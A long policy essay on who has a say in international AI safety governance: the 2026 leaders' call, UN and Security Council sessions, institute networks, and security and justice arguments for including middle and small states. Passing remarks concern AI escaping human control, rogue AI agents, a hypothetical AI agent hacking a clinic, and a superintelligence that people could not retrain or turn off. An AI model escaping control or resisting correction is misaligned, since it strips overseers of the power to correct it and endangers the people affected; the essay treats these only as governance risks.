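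The signatories at launch represented 20 countries and the European Commission, though news reports gave different totals. The Finnish president's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), which matches the published list. Finland appears twice, through its president and its prime minister, and the list includes Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the Commission. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale* counted the 22 leaders as 22 states. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, gave 21 countries plus the Commission, perhaps by counting Finland twice. The list stayed open to other leaders, so later totals could be higher.

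The twenty signatories are varied but don't reflect the makeup of the world. Eleven are European, not counting Türkiye. Kenya and South Africa are the only African countries, and the launch list includes no low-income countries and none from Latin America, the Caribbean or South Asia. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* described Singapore as the only Asian signatory, although Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates also signed.

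The Commission's signature complicates the European figures. Only eight of the EU's 27 members had signed for themselves, so people in the other nineteen, including France, Italy, Poland and Sweden, were covered only by the Commission's signature.

The United States, China, Britain and India also stayed out at the launch. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggested that some of the absent governments might want to lead their own initiative instead of signing someone else's. Britain said it preferred to work on standards through the G20, a group of large economies that it chairs in 2027. Later events fit this explanation for Britain and France. On 9 November France published the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that by early December the British prime minister,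 Andy Burnham, was calling for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call and promised shutdown mechanisms, although CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticized it as weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The September Call contains demands on companies, but only political leaders could sign it. Small states might get more from a text that companies sign, as long as those states can help write the companies' promises.

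### What kind of institution?

Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the institution he had in mind to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA is a useful model for representation because it gives weight to technical capability without giving the most capable states full control. Its board has 35 members. The outgoing board designates some of them for their advanced nuclear technology, including the most advanced country in each region, and a conference of all IAEA member states elects the rest. No country has a veto on the board.

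The board of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA would always include the United States and China, but it would also have a seat for the African country most advanced in AI and elected seats for which Malawi or Barbados could stand. It is unclear whether the leading AI powers would let this board send inspectors into their data centres. Most states that accept IAEA inspections do so under a treaty they chose to join.

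Stubb and Støre were flexible about where the institution should sit. DCNews, citing Politico, reports that Stubb preferred a body within the UN but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject it merely for being there. Støre hoped the G7 and G20 would take up the subject because they are more focused than the UN.

That might bring in the United States, but it would exclude many of the governments that signed. Only five of the twenty countries (Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye) belong to the G20 in their own right, and only two belong to the G7. Kenya is represented indirectly in the G20 through the African Union. Even G20 membership does not guarantee an invitation to its summits. In November 2025 President Trump announced that the United States, as host, would not invite South Africa to the 2026 summit.

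### The Security Council session of 23 September

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate that September, whereas five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Governments had no trouble being heard on the subject. The Security Council, which can issue binding decisions, also discussed AI on 23 September.

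France, which held the Council's rotating presidency, convened the session, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security because it makes cyber, biological and chemical knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain.

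Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He had told the Council a year earlier that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take centralised control of AI. China took the opposite position. Two days after the session, the United States accepted an incident channel with China, so it objects to many governments having authority over AI, but not to every international arrangement.

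Three of the Call's twenty signatory countries (Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia) had elected seats on the Council in 2026. The other seventeen had none, but Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, addressed the session. The Council may invite experts as well as governments, and it had reason to hear from him because his company knows what its models can do. The invitation let a private developer speak to the Council, which Kenya, a signatory of the Call, had no automatic right to do.

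ChannelNews reports that Amodei proposed that members start with narrow agreements they could all support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also wanted testing and verification that kept up with the technology, so that states could see what frontier models can do and check one another's promises. His third proposal was common tests for loss of control and misuse, and a system for notifying states of AI incidents that seriously affect global security. Other states would benefit from all three if the results went to everyone, but most governments would be no better informed if the Council kept the results to itself.

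The General Assembly could vote to create an institution over American objections, as it did when it appointed the scientific panel's members. But such a body could not enter an American laboratory without American consent, and the United States would veto a Security Council resolution to compel entry.

### A host and a sponsor

A small state can also call its own meeting, as Barbados did in November 2026 when it hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. A host has a large say in the agenda and the guest list but no power over what the guests do afterwards. Mia Mottley used the attention to demand compensation for harm by AI agents and the right to switch off a foreign model. The French president replied to the summit by video with a proposal about market access. Guterres called for talks on a global safety framework, allAfrica reported.

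Barbados was not on the Call's launch list and had no seat on the Security Council. Raising questions about liability with senior officials was a considerable achievement for such a small country. Still, an AI lab in California could ignore the answers until a government with a larger market adopted them.

In July 2025 China proposed a more permanent arrangement, a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with Shanghai as the likely headquarters, and presented it partly as a way to help developing countries catch up. Members' influence would depend less on how many states joined than on whether each had an equal vote, whether China could block a decision alone, who appointed the head, and who funded the budget.

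The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, another organisation that China initiated and hosts, shows that a dominant founder can run an institution that serves countries with which it disagrees. China holds roughly 26% of the votes, so it can block the most important decisions, which need 75%, but it needs other members' support to pass anything. India is one of the bank's largest borrowers despite its border dispute with China.

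AI would make independence harder because a country that relies on Chinese models, chips and technicians needs continuing support, whereas a road built with a loan remains even if relations sour. A member has a say if it can vote down a proposal, read the accounts and complain about an unsafe Chinese model without losing that support. Receiving technology on terms it cannot change does not give it a say. The same test applies to American-led groups such as Pax Silica and to China's existing AI partnerships.

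### The network of institutes

Some states take part through technical work instead. In November 2024, government institutes that study AI safety launched an international network in San Francisco. Its ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, having dropped "safety" from its name, as the summits did.

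Kenya was the network's only African founder, and China was not among the ten founding members. The membership is too narrow to represent the world. Unlike the UN panel, however, the members employ people who run tests, and they can compare methods without first agreeing on a political statement. Kenyan participants in the joint exercise on multilingual safeguards helped produce evidence that the developers had not supplied.

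That exercise used models that anyone can download. To test an unreleased model, the institutes need the developer's cooperation. They may also need the agreement of the developer's government, since the United States blocked Britain's early access. A Kenyan institute in the same position would have had less influence in Washington than Britain's.

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for an international body to set containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of serious incidents that would eventually be public. Public access would help the many governments with no institute and no seat, since they could read the registry without joining anything. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and has attributed the recent incidents mainly to engineering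 failures.

### Influence through domestic law

A state can also try to influence developers by regulating the use of their models on its own territory. Schwab and colleagues examined how far twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, had done so by 30 July 2026. They read primary legal texts and recorded what duty each provision imposed, on whom, and with what legal force. They also recorded when a jurisdiction had no provision of a given kind, if they could confirm it.

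The provisions covered four areas: assessing risks to society as a whole, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Jurisdictions active in at least three of the four areas | 16 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with at least one provision in every area | 11 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with more than one provision in every area | 5 of 20 |
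| Share of provisions in binding law | 22% |
| Jurisdictions outside the EU with a binding duty on developers to evaluate models | None |

Most of these governments have addressed the right subjects, but mostly in non-binding guidance and strategies. Even among the binding instruments, three-quarters do not define general-purpose AI, because legislators wrote many of them for other purposes. Incident reports, for example, often go through channels that banks or other supervised firms already used, so a company that sells AI to a bank may hear from the bank's regulator only indirectly.

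The prohibitions concern what a person does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. An authority enforcing a rule about use has to wait until someone misuses the system. Almost none of the evaluation bodies in the sample has the power to act on its findings, so one could discover that a model helps with bioweapons and have no authority to keep it off the market.

Schwab and colleagues report a disagreement about whether European rules change models sold elsewhere. One view is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and just give European customers fuller documentation. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a different version for each market would cost too much, so the code becomes the worldwide baseline for companies that sign it. The first view fits rules that require only paperwork,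 while the second fits measures that alter a model's training.

The study is a working paper about what rules exist. It did not measure whether companies changed their behaviour, so its findings show the potential for influence more than actual influence. Schwab and colleagues argue that jurisdictions can close domestic gaps now, before the world agrees on which AI capabilities to prohibit. For example, Kenya could require any company selling a frontier model there to report serious incidents. Several African governments could agree on the same form and deadline, which would make the requirement harder to ignore.

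### Are universal forums too slow?

Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objects that negotiating a worldwide agreement takes years, during which companies can carry on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing European legislation and existing laws against computer intrusion, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions.

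The UN's talks on state behaviour in cyberspace give this objection a good deal of support. Russia first raised the subject in the General Assembly in 1998, and it took until 2015 for a group of experts from 20 governments to agree on eleven norms, such as not damaging another state's critical infrastructure. The norms are voluntary, and states have kept attacking one another's networks. Frontier models improve so quickly that a rule that took 17 years to write would apply to models no longer in use.

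But the talks don't show that including everyone caused the delay. The 20-member group and its 25-member successor were both small, and the successor broke up in 2017 without a report after a dispute about how international law applies to cyberattacks. In 2019 a new group open to all UN members started work alongside another small one. The open group reached agreement in March 2021, two months before the small group did. The main obstacle was disagreement among powerful states with capable hackers, which belonged to the small groups as well as the open one.

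The open talks also led governments to set up, by 2024, a directory of contacts they could call about a serious cyber incident. Governments could set up a similar directory for AI without agreeing on superintelligence or on what fairness means. With one, OpenAI would not have had to write to a public tip-off address in Australia.

Smaller settings have not moved quickly on AI either. The incident channel between the United States and China had no agreed definition of an incident by early December 2026. Ya Libnan notes that Congress had passed no new law eleven weeks after Amodei's September call for oversight. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the bloc's AI Act was already enough to deal with rogue AI systems, which shows little interest in the stricter enforcement that Spielkamp wants.

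His proposal would protect people in Europe and America first. If fines made the developers more careful, people in Malawi would benefit too, but a European regulator would have no duty to warn them or to test a model in Chichewa. A better answer to the delay is to let a few capable states begin an urgent measure, such as incident notification, provided that any state can join and that warnings go to every at-risk state from the start. The slower forum would then decide questions on which one group of countries should not bind the rest, such as what a permanent institution may inspect.

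### Does a government's seat represent its people?

A seat at the UN belongs to a government, and the government may not care much about the people it represents. Four of the Call's twenty countries (Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates) are rated "not free" by the research organisation Freedom House. If an AI agent harmed a persecuted minority in one of them, the government might not complain on the minority's behalf, and might even have bought the agent itself.

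Giving such governments more power can make this worse. An autocrat with the emergency switch that Mottley wants for Barbados could cut off a translation service before an election. The danger is plausible, since Uganda shut down the internet during its 2021 election.

Giving each state one vote also gives people in less populous states more voting weight than people in larger ones. The 97 least populous UN members could form a majority in the General Assembly with well under a tenth of the world's population, while India has one vote for more than 1.4 billion people. Someone who accepts the all-affected principle will find one vote per state a crude way to apply it.

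Excluding a bad government does not give its people a better representative. If Kazakhstan had no seat, decisions about risks to Kazakhs would fall to governments they had even less chance of influencing. Rulers and citizens also share an interest in avoiding some dangers. An engineered virus in the capital would threaten an autocrat along with everyone else there, so a warning would help them all. Their interests overlap much less on surveillance, bias and censorship, so a government's seat is better evidence that its people are represented on biosecurity than on civil liberties.

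International bodies can represent a country's people through more than its government. In the International Labour Organization, each country sends four delegates, two from the government, one representing employers and one representing workers, and each votes separately. Kenya's worker delegate can therefore vote against the Kenyan government. An AI institution could reserve votes for delegates representing people who label data or review disturbing material, though a hostile government could try to pick obedient ones. The Global Dialogue already admits civil society groups but gives them no vote, and some groups with the most to say about conditions in Nairobi may be unable to afford the trip to Geneva.

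Publishing test results and incident reports avoids some of these difficulties. If they went only to governments, a Kazakh doctor would depend on officials to pass on a warning about the hospital's AI system. The doctor could read a public warning directly, as could a journalist or an opposition politician. Some details would have to stay secret until engineers had fixed the flaws, because criminals could exploit them. In Australia, parliament obtained the emails about the Medicare breach and questioned OpenAI's executive in public, which let citizens check how both their government and the company handled the case.

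## The security case for including other states

Some analysts argue that the leading AI powers will be less safe themselves if they leave other governments out of AI safety governance, so even a president who cared only about American lives should include them. This argument doesn't rely on claims of justice, such as the claim a Kazakh doctor has to be told that her hospital's AI system is unsafe, whether or not anyone in Washington gains by telling her.

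Cecil Abungu, Michelle Malonza and Sumaya Nur Adan made an early version of this case in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (2023). They observed that research on preventing an AI catastrophe dealt almost entirely with the United States, China and Europe, as though the Global South could only look on. They argued that countries such as India and Singapore could have a considerable effect, partly because of how companies build and use advanced models and partly because developing countries have often shaped multilateral rules. In 2024 the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, in which Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues discussed developing countries' own reasons for taking an interest.

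Six security arguments recur in this literature, and each depends on two claims. The first is that a leading power cannot protect itself without something another state controls, such as that state's factories or police. The second is that the other state will help only if it has a say. The second claim is usually harder to support, because a powerful government can also buy or force cooperation.

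### Dangerous work can move

Some rules fail as soon as one country fails to apply them. Adan made this argument in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, published on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, shortly before the 2023 Bletchley summit. She expects AI capabilities to spread as development gets cheaper and technical knowledge is more widely shared. If a single government then let a laboratory publish software that helps to design biological weapons, people everywhere could download it. Such software needs little computing power, so laboratories in many countries may already be able to make it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, makes a similar argument about bans on AI development, which developers can generally avoid by moving abroad.

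The cheaper the software is to make, the more countries matter. Suppose each country has a 99% chance of preventing a release in a given year, independently of the others. If laboratories in 20 countries could make the software, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 82%. If laboratories in 190 countries could make it, the chance falls to about 15%.

Training a frontier model is still extremely expensive, so two governments may be enough to control the largest models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes this view. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt work on superintelligence. It relies on the United States and China to bring other developers into the agreement or suppress their work, with economic sanctions if necessary.

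Suppression works better against large projects than small ones. A data centre with 100,000 chips can be detected by its power use and in satellite images. To find three biologists with a rented server, the leading powers would need help from local police and regulators who understood the danger. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warns that most decision-makers lack the data, tools and networks to prepare for the next AI cyber crisis, apart from the few with access to the most powerful models. The weakest-link argument therefore supports giving every government training and information. It is a weaker argument for giving every government a vote on the rules, because a regulator can enforce rules that other countries wrote.

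### Suppliers can refuse

The chip-supply states are in a stronger position because a limit on frontier training is easier to enforce if the makers of chips and chipmaking machines cooperate. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) argues that middle powers can have far more influence than their size suggests. Dutch lithography machines are the obvious example. In a less familiar one, Liu reports that Germany and South Korea purify about 69% of China's silicon, although China is the largest producer of the raw material.

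A supplier can lose this kind of power by using it. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, and South Korea responded by developing its own producers. The United States can also pressure suppliers, because some of its export rules cover foreign goods that depend on American technology. The Netherlands therefore doesn't have sole control over where its machines go.

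Liu answers that small groups of countries should combine their strengths. Four companies, one each from France, Israel, the United States and Sweden, specialise in different elements of making optical parts for advanced AI chips. If each country needs the others, none gains much by cutting them off. Some products are also much harder to replace than chemicals, and a rival would probably need many years to copy the most advanced Dutch machines.

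After the United States tightened chip controls in 2022 and 2023, South Korea obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep sending American equipment to their factories in China. In mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might withdraw the waivers. They show that the United States sometimes has to accommodate a supplier, but they protected South Korean exports and gave South Korea no say over the safety of frontier models.

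### Rivals may need a referee

Neither leading power is likely to accept the other's word that its models are safe. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, sees an opening here for "technological swing states", middle powers with technical skill that have not committed themselves wholly to either side. Ha-Chi Tran, who is at the London School of Economics, reasons as follows:

1. Modern AI models are opaque. Even someone with a model's full weights may be unable to tell why it gave a particular answer.
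2. Trust therefore has to rest on procedures such as audits, certificates and incident reports. Medicine regulators have long worked this way, approving drugs on the strength of clinical trials without fully understanding how they act.
3. The United States and China cannot credibly check each other's capabilities or promises.
4. A capable third country that both of them trust could certify, mediate and translate between their systems of rules.

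Tran illustrates the argument with three countries. South Korea delays commitments to keep its options open, because it depends on China for sales and on the United States for security. Singapore works with each power on particular tasks and offers ready-made procedures, such as its 2019 AI governance framework. India changes what governments talk about. When it hosted the G20 in 2023, it moved the AI discussion away from precaution and security towards development and inclusion.

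These cases support the claim that middle powers can gain some influence from the rivalry. They don't show the fourth step, because no third country in these cases checked an American model for China or a Chinese model for the United States. Tran calls the study an initial exploration, doesn't claim that the three governments acted on a deliberate strategy, and leaves out the European Union.

Trust is the main difficulty. China might regard a South Korean inspector as an American one, since South Korea is a US ally, and both China and the United States would fear leaks. Inspections under the Korean armistice of 1953 met similar distrust. Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia formed a commission to check that neither side brought in new forces. Each side accused the members the other had chosen of obstruction or spying, and the inspections in the South ended in 1956.

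A referee does not need to see secrets, however. In 1976 Sweden proposed an international group of seismologists to work out how to detect underground nuclear tests. The group's methods contributed to the 1996 test-ban treaty's monitoring system, which has stations in 89 countries and shares its data with all treaty members. A similar group for AI could agree on tests and reporting formats without handling anyone's model weights. A state does not have to be neutral or large to take part in such a group.

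### Excluded states can cause trouble

The most direct security argument is that governments with no stake in an arrangement may undermine it. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute in Washington makes this argument about military AI in *The Strategic Imperative of Inclusion* (2025), a note published by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies for an international commission launched by the Dutch government. He expects exclusion to cause resentment and leave blind spots in the rules, because the great powers write the rules while many of the weapons appear in places like the Sahel and the Horn of Africa.

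Soliman's best evidence is Turkish drones. The manufacturer of the Bayraktar TB2 has export agreements with 35 countries, so an understanding between Washington and Beijing that left out Türkiye would miss a major supplier. Soliman also claims that middle powers stabilise world politics by balancing competing interests. The drones are weak evidence for this, since Turkish sales have helped spread the technology to several wars. They show why a rule needs Türkiye's agreement, but not that Türkiye would use its influence to encourage restraint.

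Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *The Awareness Gap* that many middle powers do not grasp how fast AI is advancing and may react badly once they do. A country that failed to secure chips and data centres in time might accept Chinese ones on terms that tied it to Chinese suppliers for years. It might block exports of chipmaking equipment, regulate AI so heavily that foreign companies earned less, or even sabotage data centres. Or its economy might collapse if foreign AI companies took over the work of people whose taxes paid for pensions and hospitals.

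Carrying out these threats could hurt the country making them more than anyone else. In a later essay, Leicht himself calls the use of chip leverage to stop AI "economically suicidal". But a government that expects ruin either way may not be deterred. Another weakness of the argument is that if Washington listened only to countries capable of sabotage, other governments would have a reason to acquire that capability.

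Part of the argument also depends on the audience. A partnership between Kenya and a Chinese company may be a loss to the United States without making the world less safe. The Chinese government would worry instead about an American partnership.

### Governments keep rules they helped to write

Adan predicts that states will be more committed to an agreement if they take part from the start, before early drafts fix features that later members cannot accept. She also warns that China will gain supporters if Western countries exclude the Global South. She gives two examples of exclusion that ended in failure: the Multilateral Agreement on Investment, which rich countries negotiated in the 1990s, and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement of 2011.

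Neither the Multilateral Agreement on Investment nor the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement is clear evidence that excluding states makes agreements fail, because opposition within the excluding group contributed much to both failures. France pulled out of the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament voted down the counterfeiting agreement in 2012. Adan also lists counterexamples, such as the minimum tax on large companies, which began with discussions in the OECD and G20 and later expanded to more than 130 countries. Small groups can reach agreement more quickly, and other countries sometimes join later.

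The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a better test. China and India stayed out at first. In 1990 the members created a fund to help developing countries switch to safer chemicals, and gave those countries half the seats on the committee that runs it. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The case shows that a rule can need countries that did not cause most of the problem, although it is unclear whether the money or the seats mattered more because the members offered both together.

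A comparable AI agreement would need to include every country whose territory could host the activity it bans. That includes India now and perhaps Nigeria within a decade. Malawi's compliance would matter later, if at all, for rules about very large models, but much sooner for rules about cheap biological software.

### Allies should fear a single winner too

The last of the six arguments concerns the interests of America's allies. In a 2026 newsletter essay on how middle powers could avoid being left behind, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects American companies to develop superintelligence. The United States might then produce, for example, 99% of the world's output and have overwhelming military power. Japan, Britain and the rest of Europe would depend on its goodwill, and if American democracy failed, there would be no comparable power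 to resist the result.

The essay proposes a plan in two stages. In the first, middle powers use the United States' need for their help against China to insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. To gain leverage, they build data centres for the frontier developers, invest in them and support American foreign policy. Their fallback is to send chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In the second stage, much later, they might demand the means to destroy American data centres, for use if Washington broke the deal.

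The second stage protects middle powers in case their leverage runs out. They would demand that any American superintelligence refuse to help attack or dominate them. The United States could still grow much richer than its allies, but it could not use the AI to take away their sovereignty.

Forethought acknowledges that this promise would be very hard to make binding. Americans could retrain, replace or turn off the AI unless they had permanently handed it a large share of political and military power, a step voters might find insane. Checking the promise would mean predicting who would win a struggle between the AI and the people trying to change it. The first stage also has a problem, because an ally's threat to side with China is credible only if the ally would prefer dependence on Beijing.

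Stronger middle powers also create risks. Forethought lists war, faster racing and greater difficulty in containing weapons such as engineered viruses. An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose any powerful state has a 5% chance of falling under a reckless government in a given decade. With one dominant state, there is a 5% chance that nobody is left to restrain such a government. With three equally powerful states whose risks are independent, the chance that all three fall under reckless governments is only about 0.01%. But the chance that at least one does rises to 14%, and one may be enough to release a virus.

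Having several powers protects against tyranny but can make other dangers worse. The argument is also little help in deciding how many states to include. Adding Japan and Germany might provide most of the protection, and the essay is explicitly about liberal democracies with influence over AI.

### A coalition against superintelligence

Under Forethought's plan, middle powers try to profit from a race that the United States is running, whereas *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes that they stop it. The proposal comes from Conjecture, a London AI company, and ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. It starts from what it calls the "Vassal's Wager", in which a country that cannot compete allies itself with a superpower and hopes the winner will respect its independence. Even if its ally wins, the country cannot influence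 whether the AI escapes everyone's control.

Under the proposed treaty, members would accept checks on their own AI research and press other countries to do the same. They would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. If a country outside the treaty crossed agreed red lines, all members would respond together, moving from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat dangerous research as an imminent attack and claim a right of self-defence.

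The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. No member would have to confront a superpower before then. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia have around 30% of world output but only about 9% of its people, so to meet the population requirement they would need India, or several countries such as Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and Bangladesh. Populous countries would therefore have something to offer even without chips, although Malawi would add only about 0.3% of the world's population and Barbados almost nothing.

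As the coalition grew, staying out would become more expensive. In the plan's best outcome, one superpower joins to weaken the other, which then has to join too. But the plan acknowledges that timing is critical. A government that believed superintelligence was close might accept enormous economic losses for a chance at total victory, in which case sanctions would not be enough.

The United States could also press members one at a time, offering each a private deal to leave. Supporters have suggested heavy penalties for defection, but accept that the coalition would hold only if its leaders were convinced that superintelligence threatened their countries. Dye (2026), in *The Chances for a “Middle Powers” Strategic Alignment Don’t Look Good*, doubts that middle powers share enough ideology for any lasting movement. The plan might also cause the war it is meant to prevent, because a superpower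 could regard "self-defence" against its data centres as an unprovoked attack.

### Leicht's objection

Leicht thinks this whole approach is mistaken. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), he says that safety advocates treat middle powers as a means of changing what happens in the United States and China. He wants advocates to help middle powers pursue their own interests.

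Leicht's first reason is that foreign attempts to regulate AI don't work. The EU has repeatedly delayed enforcement of its AI Act. Leicht regards the Act's code of practice for general-purpose models as an effective tool, but expects a company that finds a rule too burdensome to enlist the US government against it. He thinks UN calls for red lines are even less likely to succeed, because Washington will not let other countries dictate its AI policy. Foreign regulation succeeded in the past when specialists could settle it quietly, but presidents and voters now pay attention to AI, so the next attempt will meet resistance earlier.

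Second, Leicht believes the attempt does harm. American opponents can dismiss safety rules as European or globalist. In the middle powers, advocates appear to put a global mission ahead of the country they want to advise. Some hesitated to support European data centres and frontier models because they feared adding another competitor to the race, and Leicht thinks such hesitation is likely to lose them influence. He thinks the Conjecture and ControlAI plan is honest about what controlling the superpowers would take, and that this makes it impossible to win support for. The plan gives members no way to leave if they change their minds, and it offers large rewards for defecting.

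Leicht's third reason is that money, staff and credibility are scarce. He would spend them on four tasks:

1. Defending middle powers against misuse, since criminals may target their rich populations before their governments are ready.
2. Preventing mass poverty in countries where AI replaces workers but whose governments cannot easily tax the companies that own it.
3. Avoiding the conflicts that could break out if some countries fall behind suddenly.
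4. Helping governments to write serious national AI strategies, even if this makes them less interested in safety regulation for a while.

One example of the strategy is "compute-for-access", which Leicht described to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. A country offers a frontier developer a large data centre, ideally about a gigawatt within one to two years, and in return asks for the same models that American customers get. The developer then has a reason to lobby Washington against any restriction that would break the contract. Leicht expects this to protect ordinary commercial access better than access to the most sensitive models, for which the country would also have to meet strict security standards.

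Leicht's objection exposes a gap in the six arguments but does not refute them, and he makes one of them himself when he warns about instability. Most of them explain why the United States needs Japan but not what Japan would get, which is what a Japanese minister wants to know.

One reply comes from ControlAI's Andrea Miotti, who argues in Persuasion (2026) that countries must ban superintelligence if they want to stay in control, which is itself an appeal to national interest. Leicht had anticipated this, and answers that nobody has got very far in persuading smaller governments that extinction risk is their main priority.

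Schwab and colleagues address Leicht's critique directly. They think the published record is not yet enough to settle it, because existing surveys list countries' AI laws but not the duties those laws impose. They agree that a middle power acting alone cannot write a treaty that binds frontier laboratories, but think these countries can build what a treaty would need, such as evaluation bodies and reporting channels. Their own finding that most existing provisions are non-binding gives his critique some support.

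A third reply questions whether countries must choose between national and global interests. In an online discussion of the essay, Oladimeji, who has discussed AI with Nigerian officials, reports that they find talk of extinction abstract and Western. They respond to the fear that Nigeria's data and labour will enrich San Francisco while Nigerians lose their jobs. Yet an official who understands misuse and failures of oversight can both protect Nigerians and contribute more to international talks. Oladimeji adds that countries such as Nigeria must first get into the discussion, a problem that Leicht's advice to established middle powers does not address.

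Events since January support both sides. Washington blocked Britain's early access to new models, much as Leicht would expect. But OpenAI cooperated with the Australian inquiry, which suggests that a foreign government may get more from a developer than from Washington, at least when the developer's own conduct has embarrassed it.

### What the arguments offer each group

| Argument | Chip-supply states | Rich allies without a frontier developer | Large emerging economies | Small or poor states |
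|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | Strong | Strong | Strong, and growing | Moderate, mainly for cheap capabilities |
| Chokepoints | Very strong | Weak, apart from some specialised parts | Weak, apart from minerals | Almost none |
| Verification | Moderate, since they have the skills but are close to the US | Moderate, for the same reason | Strong for India | Weak, with Singapore an exception |
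| Stability | Strong, since they can stop supplies | Moderate, since they can close markets | Strong, since they can turn to the rival | Weak, unless a war could spread |
| Compliance | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak until the technology spreads |
| Concentrated power | Strong | Strong | Moderate | The same fear, but no leverage |

These ratings are judgements about typical members of each group, so they don't fit every state. The Democratic Republic of Congo, for example, is poor but mines most of the world's cobalt, and Singapore is grouped with the small states only because of its size.

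Malawi does badly in nearly every row. It can't make a compute-for-access deal either, because a one-gigawatt data centre would need more electricity than all the country's power stations can produce. Only the weakest-link argument clearly includes Malawi, and it offers limited benefits. It gives Washington a reason to train Malawian police and share information about laboratories that might make dangerous software. But it applies to harm that could start in Malawi and reach America, whereas most AI risk runs from America to Malawi. If an American AI agent hacked a clinic in Lilongwe, the United States could keep quiet about it without becoming less safe.

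Unlike the security case, the argument from imposed risk starts from states' exposure to danger. The two arguments reach the same conclusions about exposed states that can also do something about the danger, such as Japan, but different conclusions about exposed states that cannot.

| | Security case | Justice case |
|---|---|---|
| Ground for inclusion | What the state can do or prevent | What its people may suffer |
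| What the state receives | Enough to secure its cooperation | A justification its people could accept: a share of the benefits or a say |
| When the claim ends | When the leading power no longer needs the state | When the risk ends |
| Priority | States with the most leverage | People with the most exposure and least protection |

The third row matters even to states that are strong now. Taiwan's security claim would weaken if it lost its near-monopoly on advanced chips, but an AI disaster would threaten the Taiwanese as much as before. The security case can also favor a government that threatens to sell dangerous technology over one that behaves well, simply because the first poses a more urgent threat.

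### Arguing for justice in the language of security

Someone who cares about justice may still want to use these arguments, because a security official is more likely to act on a danger to Americans than on a duty to Malawians. But using them may strengthen the framing that left Malawi out, because saying that a country deserves a seat because it is useful suggests that other countries don't deserve one.

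Arguing for inclusion on security grounds can also change the policy. If Malawi is seen as a weak link, the obvious responses are inspections, export restrictions and pressure on its government, none of which requires asking Malawians what they want. Adan warns that rules focused on stopping the spread of dangerous technology may deepen mistrust in countries that see them as an obstacle to development, as some already did in the UN's digital negotiations.

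AIDS is a useful precedent. In January 2000 the UN Security Council discussed the epidemic in Africa as a threat to peace, in its first meeting on a health issue. Large funds followed, including a $15 billion American programme in 2003, although treatment had also become cheaper and campaigners had pressed for years on moral grounds. In *Should HIV/AIDS Be Securitized?* (2006), the political scientist Stefan Elbe accepted that the security argument could attract attention and money, but warned that it could also shift responsibility to armies and intelligence agencies and let governments treat soldiers and elites before everyone else.

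The same could happen with access to defensive AI. A programme that began by protecting foreign hospitals might end up protecting the ministries and military networks that Washington cares about most. That would depend largely on the programme's terms, including who qualified and who could complain.

Advocates can therefore use the security case to start an agreement without using it to decide whom the agreement protects. The Netherlands and South Korea have enough leverage to ask that warnings about rogue AI agents go to every country at risk, including those that supply nothing. Leicht would object that they should spend their leverage on their own citizens. But this demand would use little of it, because a developer that has written a warning for the Dutch government can send it to Malawi with almost no extra effort.
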